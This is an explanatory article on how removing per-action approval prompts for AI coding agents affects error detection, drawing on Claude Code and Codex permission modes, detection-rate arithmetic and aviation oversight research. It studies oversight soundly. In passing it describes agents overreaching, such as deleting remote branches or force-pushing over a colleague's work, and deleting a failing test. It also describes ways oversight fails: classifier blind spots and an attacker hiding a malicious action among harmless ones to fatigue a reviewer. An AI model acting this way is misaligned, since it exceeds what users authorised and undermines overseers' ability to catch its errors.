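# How removing per-action human confirmation affects the detection of AI agents' errors

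## What is per-action confirmation, and what replaces it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions such as opening files, running commands, filling in web forms and sending messages. Some of these actions are mistakes. Per-action confirmation requires a person to approve each action before the agent carries it out. Coding agents, which write and run software, often started out this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announces a more automatic setting for the company's coding agent, describes a default that requires approval for every file write and shell command.

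When a person must confirm every action, nobody can start a large task and walk away, and people who answer prompts all day tend to stop reading them. Developers have begun to drop the requirement; Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and team subscribers. The job of catching errors then falls to software that vets each action, a person who watches the agent work, or a person who reads the work afterwards. Whether these catch more errors than a person who must approve every action depends a good deal on what each of them can see, and when.

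### A short task and its prompts

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix how a billing program reads dates. The agent reads the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests and pushes the change (uploads it to the team's shared repository).

In Manual mode, edits and shell commands raise a prompt but reading does not, according to Anthropic's table of tool types. The developer therefore answers at least three prompts. Anthropic documents the prompt for a test run, which has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the exact command `npm test`, and the line "This command requires approval". The developer can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. The second and third answers reduce the number of later prompts.

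A prompt for the push, in the same layout, would show a command such as `git push origin main`. The command doesn't list the changes it will upload, so a developer has to open them separately to check them.

Other settings remove some of these prompts or all of them, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lays out. Leaving aside any rules that users add for themselves, the date task would go like this:

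| Setting | Read files | Edit a file | Run the tests | Push |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Manual | runs | prompt | prompt | prompt |
| Accept edits | runs | runs | prompt | prompt |
| Auto | runs | runs | a second model decides | a second model decides |
| Bypass permissions | runs | runs | runs | runs |

If the push fails because a colleague has uploaded something in the meantime, the agent might repeat it with the "force" option, which overwrites the colleague's work. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user authorised, even if it serves the user's goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and it set about deleting branches on the remote server.

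The agent's new code might pass every test and still swap day and month for customers in one country. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that no failed test or visible symptom reveals. The agent might also copy a real customer's record into a test file and then push that file to a public repository. This is a privacy-relevant error, an action that shares information against the norms of the setting it came from or against the wishes of the person concerned.

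### Five ways of overseeing the agent

When each action needs approval, the developer sees every edit and command before it takes effect and can prevent any error they recognise. The force option is visible in the push command. The customer's record is visible in the proposed edit but not in the later push prompt. The faulty date code is also visible, but the developer has to work through the logic to find the fault. Each prompt covers a single step, so the developer has to remember how the steps fit together.

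Approving a plan moves the human's decision to the start of the task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and edits normally stay blocked until the developer accepts it. For the date task, the plan might be to correct the parser, run the tests and push. The developer could stop a wrong approach before any work begins. But none of the three errors would appear in the plan, because each arises while the agent carries it out. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did. One of these developers had nevertheless learned never to leave an agent completely unsupervised, because it would sometimes make an important technical decision and, hours later,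 forget it and make a different one.

With live monitoring, the developer watches the agent's actions scroll past and can interrupt. This helps against errors that unfold slowly, such as drifting off task over half an hour, but does little against a forced push, which may finish before the developer reads the line. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched in real time, possibly because they gave the agent tasks small enough to finish quickly.

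An automated check replaces the human approver with software, often a second AI model. It runs before the action, so it can prevent an error, but the person sees little beyond what it blocks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model allows or blocks actions based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. Under Anthropic's current published rules, the classifier should block the forced push and the upload of personal data to a repository known to be public. It is unlikely to catch the faulty date code, because edits inside the project folder run without a classifier call and the classifier's rules concern dangerous actions, not wrong arithmetic.

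That leaves the silent defect to after-the-fact review, the inspection of finished work or of an action log. The reviewer has the most to look at: the complete change, the test results and the sequence of commands. Review at this point can't prevent what the agent has already done, but it can sometimes prevent the consequences. If a reviewer finds the swapped dates before the program goes live, no customer is affected. Finding the customer's record in a public repository is less useful, since strangers may have copied it by then. The interviewed developers discussed this form of oversight more than any other, and their thoroughness varied widely. One read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

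Developers also set limits beforehand, such as a list of forbidden commands or a sandbox, which stops the agent from writing files or reaching the network outside a closed-off area. These limits contain errors whether or not anybody notices them, so they can make low detection tolerable, although they don't detect errors themselves.

### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Engineers faced the same choices long before language models. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, management by consent means that automation proposes an action and takes it only after the operator agrees. Management by exception means that automation acts unless the operator steps in. An inattentive operator therefore delays the work under management by consent but lets errors through under management by exception.

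Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing at MIT in 1978 about remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a finer scale of ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. Agents live mostly in the middle:

- Level 5: the computer carries out its choice if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
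- Level 7: the computer acts and always reports afterwards.
- Level 8: the computer acts and reports only if the human asks.
- Level 9: the computer acts and reports only if it decides to.

Per-action confirmation is level 5. Approving a plan is also level 5, but only for the plan itself. The execution can be at a much higher level; for example, the first approval option Claude Code ordinarily offers for a finished plan is to accept it and continue in auto mode. Live monitoring resembles level 6 but usually lacks the waiting period, so it is closer to level 7 with a stop button. After-the-fact review is level 7 if the system reports without being asked and level 8 if it reports only on request.

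The automated check fits Sheridan and Verplank's scale badly. They had one human and one computer in mind, and no level covers a second computer that can overrule the first. Level 9 is probably the closest match for the human's role, because software selects what the human sees.

### Terms for what overseers catch and miss

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that the overseer notices. If an agent attempts twenty harmful commands and the developer spots five, the rate is 25%. An error counts as detected even if the overseer notices it too late to prevent it, as when a reviewer finds the customer's record a day after the push. An approval rate does not reveal the detection rate. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a perfectly attentive person would approve about as many if nearly all of the commands were harmless.

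A false alarm is a harmless action that an overseer flags or blocks as an error, such as an ordinary push to the team's own repository. A check that blocked everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate each mean little without the other.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list it among the reasons human oversight of agents often falls short. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A developer makes an error of commission by approving a deletion because its description reads "remove temporary files", even though the command names a different folder. A developer makes an error of omission by not checking what the agent pushed because no warning appeared.

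Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right, as when a developer who has seen fifty good edits doesn't open the fifty-first. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt or warning, as when a developer presses a key at the fortieth identical box before reading the command in it. Mitchell and colleagues and the makers both use a looser term, "approval fatigue", for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. It can cover either complacency or habituation.

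Removing confirmation prompts affects habituation, complacency and automation bias differently. People can no longer get used to the prompts and approve them carelessly, but they have no similar reason to become less complacent. Automation bias should shift from commission (acting on a system's wrong advice) towards omission (missing a problem because the system gave no warning), since the absence of a warning is now most of the information people have.

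### Why "no confirmation" is several conditions

An agent can run without prompts for very different reasons. In Claude Code's bypass mode, commands execute immediately with almost no checks, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments. In auto mode, the classifier checks actions instead of a person. The "don't ask" setting never prompts because it refuses every action that would have needed a prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an approval policy named `never`, under which OpenAI says the agent doesn't stop for approval prompts. An agent under that policy can't change anything if it runs in a read-only sandbox, but has no technical limits if it is given full access.

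A detection rate "without confirmation" is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the prompt. Anthropic, for example, describes its own classifier as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permissions, but arguably a regression for people who had been carefully approving each action.

Per-action confirmation varies just as much in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had pre-approved every command beginning with `python`. Since a Python command can run almost any program, those users were confirming far less than their setting suggests.

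### How products combine the arrangements

Few products rely on a single arrangement. In its standard preset, Codex reads, edits and runs commands freely inside the project folder but asks for approval before writing elsewhere or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the date task, it would make the edit and do an ordinary test run without asking, but would ask before pushing. Users can also send such requests to a reviewer agent. This changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. If the review fails or runs out of time, the action does not run.

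Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks them. Each of the remaining 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other 3. Codex can export logs of approvals and results for later inspection, but this export is off by default.

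OpenAI's ChatGPT agent operated websites for its user. OpenAI described confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry also lists a visible trace of actions and a way to pause at any time. The product seems to have been discontinued, as Spur, a vendor of customer-messaging software, writes that OpenAI has replaced it with ChatGPT Work, which asks before bookings and payments.

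Claude Code's auto mode still asks the user for confirmation in some cases. The prompts return after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Users can also write rules that force a prompt for chosen commands, or tell the agent "don't push", which the classifier then treats as a reason to block. Such an instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

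The classifier's rules have also changed. Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode listed pushing directly to the main branch as an action to block. According to the current documentation, the classifier allows a push to the repository's default branch, subject to a check of its contents, so the final step of the date task would now normally go through.

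## How can a change in error detection be calculated?

A person who stops a harmful action at a prompt has done three things: paid attention to the prompt, recognised the error, and refused. The share of harmful actions that they stop is therefore a product of three chances:

*h* = *a* × *r* × *f*

where *a* is the chance that they attend, *r* the chance that they recognise the error if they attend, and *f* the chance that they refuse if they recognise it. The smallest factor sets a ceiling. Somebody who reads one prompt in five can stop at most 20% of harmful actions, however well they know the code. The third factor is less obvious, but people do hit the wrong key, and some see a risk and accept it because they want the task finished.

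Without prompts, an error escapes only if the automated check, the person watching and the later reviewer all miss it. Suppose their misses are independent, meaning that an error which slips past one of them is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. Then the miss rates multiply:

share caught = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)

where *c*, *m* and *v* are the shares that the check, live monitoring and later review would each catch alone.

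People who answer prompts can also watch the agent and review its work, so a fair comparison includes monitoring and review both with and without prompts. In the case with prompts, *h* replaces *c*.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. The numbers in this example are invented. A careful approver attends to 90% of prompts, recognises 80% of the harmful actions they attend to and refuses 95% of those they recognise, so *h* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68%. A habitual approver has the same skill but attends to only 20% of prompts, so *h* is 15%. The automated check stops 80% of harmful actions, which is plausible given that Anthropic has reported a miss rate of 17% for its classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that classifier independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In every arrangement, monitoring catches 5% of errors and later review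 catches 30%.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped at the prompt or check (of 5) | Caught by the end, with monitoring and review (of 5) |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Careful approval | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Habitual approval | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| No approval and no check | 0 | 1.7 |
| Automated check | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Replacing the prompts with the same automated check slightly increases the number of errors caught for the careful approver and nearly doubles it for the habitual approver. Removing the prompts without a replacement lowers the number for both, but by only half an error for the habitual approver.

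### The break-even point

Replacing the approver with a check has a gain and a loss. The gain is the errors that the check stops and the person would have approved, a share of *c*(1 − *h*). The loss is the errors that the person would have stopped and the check lets through, *h*(1 − *c*). Setting the two equal gives

*c* − *ch* = *h* − *ch*, so *c* = *h*

The swap therefore prevents more errors than it lets through whenever the check stops a larger share of errors than the person did. In the example, the check has to stop more than 68% of errors to improve on the careful approver, but only more than 15% to improve on the habitual one. This result holds whether or not the check and the person catch errors independently, because the errors that both would stop cancel out. It assumes that monitoring and review stay the same.

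They may not. Someone who no longer answers a thousand prompts has more attention left for reading the finished work. If there is no automated check, better review is the main way to make up the loss, and the review rate has to rise from *v* to

*v*′ = *v* + *h*(1 − *v*)

For the habitual approver that means going from 30% to 41%, which seems achievable. The careful approver would have to reach 78%.

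This calculation still overstates the value of review, because it counts errors that the reviewer finds too late to undo. If half of the errors found in review are still reversible, the 30% is worth only 15%, and the row with no approval and no check falls from 1.7 errors to 1.0. The habitual approver then needs a review rate of 56% to make up for the lost prompts. For the careful approver, no review rate is high enough, because even a reviewer who found every error could reverse only half of them, whereas careful approval with ordinary review prevents or reverses 73%. The correction barely changes the figure for the automated check (from 4.3 errors to 4.2), because the check stops most of the errors it catches before they happen.

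### What an approval rate can show

In the example, if none of the approvers refuses a harmless action, the careful one approves 99.7% of actions, the habitual one 99.9% and a flawless one 99.5%. Although these approval rates are close, the corresponding detection rates are 68%, 15% and 100%.

What an approval rate does give is an upper limit. Nobody can stop more harmful actions than they refuse in total, so

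detection rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ share of actions that are harmful

Anthropic acknowledges that most of its prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. In the example, a 3% refusal rate would mean 30 refusals, which could include all five harmful actions or none of them. Users could be refusing every harmful action unless such actions make up more than 3% of the total. If they made up 10%, for instance, users could be stopping at most 30% of them.

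Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. This is better evidence, since it shows that the same people don't approve everything. But a plan gives a developer much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests, so some of the difference in rejection rates would remain even if they read both with equal care. A direct measurement needs a known number of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's trial with planted commands, where people stopped about one in seven.

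### Sensitivity and criterion

A person's chance of recognising an error can also vary. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two factors that affect how often people miss errors. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence they require before calling an action harmful.

Suppose each action gives the approver an impression of danger. Harmless actions average 0 on this scale and harmful ones average 2. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The approver's sensitivity is the distance between the averages, 2. An approver who refuses everything above 1 stops 84% of harmful actions and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the same approver refuses only actions above 2, they stop 50% of harmful actions and refuse about 2% of harmless ones. They miss about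 three times as many harmful actions, although their sensitivity is still 2.

Researchers work backwards from the two rates. If *H* is the share of harmful actions that a person flags and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

sensitivity (*d*′) = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A positive criterion is a leaning towards "harmless". In the example it goes from 0 to 1.

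Raising the criterion is not necessarily a mistake. Over the 1,000 actions it cuts needless refusals from about 158 to 23, at the price of 1.7 more harmful actions. The rule that minimises expected cost is to refuse when the evidence favours "harmful" by at least

(harmless actions ÷ harmful actions) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a miss)

With 995 harmless actions to 5 harmful ones, the first ratio is 199. The lower cutoff, where the impression fits either kind of action equally well, is therefore right only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a needless refusal. Missing a database deletion may well be more than 199 times as bad, but missing a clumsy edit surely isn't.

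### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a second experiment with targets of differing rarity, they missed 11% of those that appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. Wolfe and colleagues attributed this to people giving up sooner after a long run of pictures without a target, until they stop before they would normally have found one.

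Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff challenged this interpretation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people often did see the target but had already pressed the key for "absent". They ran a similar search with 20 young adults and let half of them take back their previous answer. Without that option, misses rose from 10% at a prevalence of 50% to 31% at a prevalence of 2%. With it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the formula, this moves much of the effect from recognition (*r*) to response (*f*). It also matters for prompt design, because people can't take back a "yes" if the agent starts the moment they press it. The study didn't settle the question, though. Fleck and Mitroff cite an experiment by Wolfe's group in which penalties for fast answers slowed people down, but misses stayed fairly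 high.

Later work gives the criterion a larger role. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while its effect on sensitivity, 0.13, was indistinguishable from zero. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of selective publication. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Developers who approve commands rarely get such feedback, so their criterion may shift less than it did in the laboratory.

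Attention is a third possible explanation for why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, the rarity of targets added little to the prediction of misses once they accounted for mind wandering. This surprised them, and they did not conclude that rarity has no effect of its own.

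Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, experts missed 30% of a set of cancers during normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

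All of these experiments used pictures, and reading a shell command is a different task. The effect probably has the same direction for commands, but there is no good reason to use 30% in the formula. If anything, harmful actions of any one kind are rarer than most laboratory targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

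### Attention as a limited supply

So far *a* has been a constant, but each prompt may use up some of the attention that the next one needs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect. Software scores each action for risk and passes those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity. Each further review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

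With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sends the reviewer 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer gets everything. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sends 72% and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39%. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the software sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gets the malicious action approved 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

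These results come from simulations, not a human study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to observed behaviour, and says that the result follows from that assumption. The test set is also unusual because 83 of its 125 actions call for approval or blocking.

The curve can still help show when fewer prompts would improve detection. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, with a capacity of 25 and the 5 harmful actions scattered at random, a reviewer who sees every action has an average reliability of 24% and stops 1.2 of the harmful ones. If software instead selects 60 actions for review, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, the reviewer never sees the fifth, but their average reliability rises to 79% and they stop 3.2. If the software picked the 60 at random, the selection would include only 0.3 harmful actions on average, and the reviewer would stop about 0.2. Fatigue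 alone is therefore not a reason to ask less often; the software must also be good enough at selecting harmful actions.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on what is risky, using three personas played by a language model (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance). The personas sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and blocked. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the kappa is at best a rough estimate of how much people would agree. But if human reviewers differ anywhere near as much, the count of 5 harmful actions is a matter of judgement, and so is every detection rate that divides by it.

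### Misses that coincide

The formula for several layers multiplies their miss rates, which is correct only if the layers miss errors independently. In the example, a check that misses 20% of errors and a reviewer who misses 70% would together miss 14%. But if the reviewer catches only errors that the check would have stopped anyway, the two together still miss 20%.

Anthropic's trial allows a rough test of whether people and a classifier miss errors independently, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published counts imply that both missed 110 of them, against about 100 if their misses were independent. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. That 5% amounts to 6 commands, compared with the 16 expected under independence. Six is a small number, but chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. The commands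 that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a human reviewing what the classifier allowed would catch less than half as many dangerous commands as a calculation assuming independence predicts.

Visual search shows a similar pattern when the same person looks twice. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that misses were almost entirely random for clearly visible targets, but people tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. A second look therefore helps most with errors that are easy to spot.

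One reason to do the calculation separately for each kind of error is that an average over all errors would hide a loss in one kind. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't examine ordinary edits inside the project folder, so *c* is zero for a fault such as the swapped day and month. Unless review improves, removing the prompt for that edit can only reduce detection of such faults, even if the classifier is far better than a person at catching forced pushes and leaked records.

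### Unequal harm

Counting errors gives each one the same weight, even if some do more harm. Suppose four of the five harmful actions each take an hour to repair and the fifth takes 100 hours. A check that stops the four small ones has a detection rate of 80% but prevents only 4 of the 104 hours of repair, while a person who stops only the large one prevents 100 hours with a detection rate of 20%. The calculation can account for this by weighting each error by the harm it does, then comparing the expected harm from undetected errors under each arrangement. The break-even condition stays the same, except that *c* and *h* are now shares of harm instead of shares of errors.

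Severity weights are hard to find. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company. A scale like this ranks errors but doesn't show how many overwritten scratch files equal one lost database, and the break-even point can depend on that number.

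## Do pilots and controllers catch more automation errors when they must consent to each action?

A person who must approve an action can stop an error only if they recognise it. Aviation researchers have tested how well pilots, air traffic controllers and operators of unmanned aircraft, most of whom know their equipment well, recognise automation errors. Pilots who must consent to the automation's proposals miss many of its errors. People who only monitor the automation also miss many, particularly when they have other work to do. Few experiments have directly compared requiring consent with monitoring alone, and their results conflict.

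### Errors that pilots approve

Air traffic controllers direct an airliner by sending its crew clearances, for example to descend to a certain altitude. A clearance can arrive as a digital message that the crew can load directly into the flight management computer, which plans the route and guides the autopilot. The pilots then have to judge whether the clearance makes sense and whether the computer will carry it out properly.

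Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, each with a different conflict. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed or step in. Often they didn't notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure.

In some descents the conflict was in the goal: the clearance itself was wrong. An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), gives the example of a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In other descents the clearance was acceptable but the automation implemented it badly, doing less than the pilot expected, doing more, or doing the job in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting these implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

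Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson (2001) explains how the two interact in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review for the US Air Force. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead look at the indication that should confirm what they expect. This works well for noticing that the automation has failed to do something, but badly for noticing that it has done something extra.

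When a crew enters a new landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions on the current route, because these may no longer apply. Checking that the runway has changed doesn't reveal the missing restrictions, and according to Olson, pilots often don't look for them. Overreach by a coding agent can go unnoticed in the same way. A developer who asked for old branches to be deleted, and checks that they are gone, has no particular reason to look at what else the agent deleted.

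Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Because these pilots had at least opened the page, the figure roughly measures how often pilots fail to recognize an error after attending to the relevant information, but only for one error on one badly designed display.

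Consent can also fail because the same instruction means different things in different circumstances. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Similarly, a shell command that deletes the folder `build` may be harmless in one directory and disastrous in another, so a developer can read it correctly and still approve an error.

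It is therefore hard to give a single recognition rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approver attends to 90% of prompts and refuses 95% of the errors they recognise. They recognise 90% of the errors they expect but only 20% of the rest. If half of all errors are expected ones, the approver stops 47% of the total. If only a fifth are, the same approver stops 29%. If the agent improved and no longer made the expected errors, the approver's detection rate would fall, even though fewer errors got through in total.

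In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. But the finding about low trust in the automation counts against the view that people miss errors simply because they trust machines too much. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well and so knew less about what to expect from it, though that is a guess.

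In a survey published in 1998, Olson and Sarter found that pilots prefer automation that asks for consent before acting. There are good reasons for that preference, including the chance to refuse. But the later experiment shows that pilots can have the final say over an action without understanding what they are agreeing to.

### Monitoring alongside other work

Operators who don't have to consent must find errors by monitoring. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when reliability was constant. The researchers took this as the first experimental evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance.

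When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or variable. The difference when they had other tasks therefore seems to have come from how they divided their attention. People have little reason to keep checking a system that behaves the same way for 20 minutes, but more reason if its reliability keeps changing. This is discouraging for monitoring software agents, because much of the appeal of an agent that doesn't ask for confirmation is that its user can do something else.

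Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, compared air traffic controllers who actively directed aircraft with controllers who only monitored them. In heavy traffic, controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they were only monitoring.

People can come to rely on an automated warning system in place of their own checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce and followed its wrong recommendations, even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

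Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that professional pilots make both kinds of error too. Making the pilots accountable for their performance didn't significantly improve it, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. A developer's sincere statement that they checked an agent's work may therefore be poor evidence that they did.

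Some experiments measure situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, rather than error detection. In *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, Dao, Brandt and colleagues had airline pilots fly 80-minute simulated arrivals into Louisville. Pilots, controllers or an automated system had most of the responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, depending on the session. Every three minutes the pilots received a question, such as what the nearest aircraft's heading was, and they could check their displays to answer it.

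On average, pilots took about 14 seconds to answer questions when they were mainly responsible, 16 when controllers were, and 17 when the automation was. They answered 84%, 81% and 79% correctly, but these differences in accuracy were not statistically significant among the seven pilots analysed. The researchers switched off the pilots' conflict-detection tool in the automated sessions, so the slower answers may be partly due to missing information rather than a more passive role.

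An earlier experiment by the same group may be more relevant to the design of approval prompts. Pilots faced short traffic conflicts under three conditions. They worked out a new route themselves, received a proposed route they could accept or revise, or received one they could evaluate but not change. Their awareness was lowest when they could only evaluate the proposal. When they could revise it, their awareness was no different from when they worked out the route themselves. Most approval prompts for software agents are closer to the evaluate-only condition, so an approver who could edit the command might understand it better than one who can only answer yes or no. The experiment didn't test whether being able to revise a proposal helps people catch more errors.

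### The difficulty of knowing when to step in

An operator who notices trouble must still decide whether it justifies taking over. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examines a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers stepped in only when necessary. No such system existed, so the researchers invented incidents that could occur in one and asked experienced practitioners to resolve them together. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher took part in the study that the paper describes in most detail.

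An aircraft loses its radio just after reporting that it is starting to climb. Its altitude reports also stop, and two streams of traffic are about to cross nearby. One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once, but the others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the aircraft further apart than necessary. They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, but that would flood the controller with messages. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft might push them into the path of those behind, and a general warning would be of little use when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one of them asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't "have all the parameters".

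Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, the controller has too little evidence to justify restrictions, which would have to cover many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which ones are in danger. Later the evidence is better, but there may be no time to use it. Dekker and Woods doubt that training or experience can remove the problem. Intervening early leaves no evidence of whether it was needed, so controllers who never see the feared collision may gradually go back to waiting, until a close call makes them intervene early again.

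The study is limited because the practitioners worked with a static picture of a radar screen and no strict time limit, and the researchers measured no detection rate. It is best read as an account of how a decision to intervene goes wrong. It does, however, distinguish two things an overseer might notice. Dekker and Woods use "anomaly" for trouble in the process and "exception" for a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling the trouble well. For a coding agent, a failed test is an anomaly, and deleting the test in response is grounds for an exception. An alarm for failed tests would go off constantly during normal work and might stop when the agent deleted the test.

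Software that flags problems for a human doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to choose the threshold. If it is low, alerts come before they mean much, and if it is high, the person takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. Claude Code's auto mode uses this type of threshold to bring back its prompts. By then, the user may have been away from the task for an hour and has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

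Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that continuously reports how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor could ask questions before it reached its limit. A coding agent could similarly report that it has tried four approaches to the same bug, or that a small fix now involves thirty files.

### Consent against exception

Experiments on unmanned aircraft come closest to a direct test. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that consent produced the best performance and situation awareness in that experiment. Ruff and a partly different group found no difference in a follow-up two years later. Overall performance in such a task also includes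 much besides catching the automation's errors, so even the first result is weak evidence about error detection.

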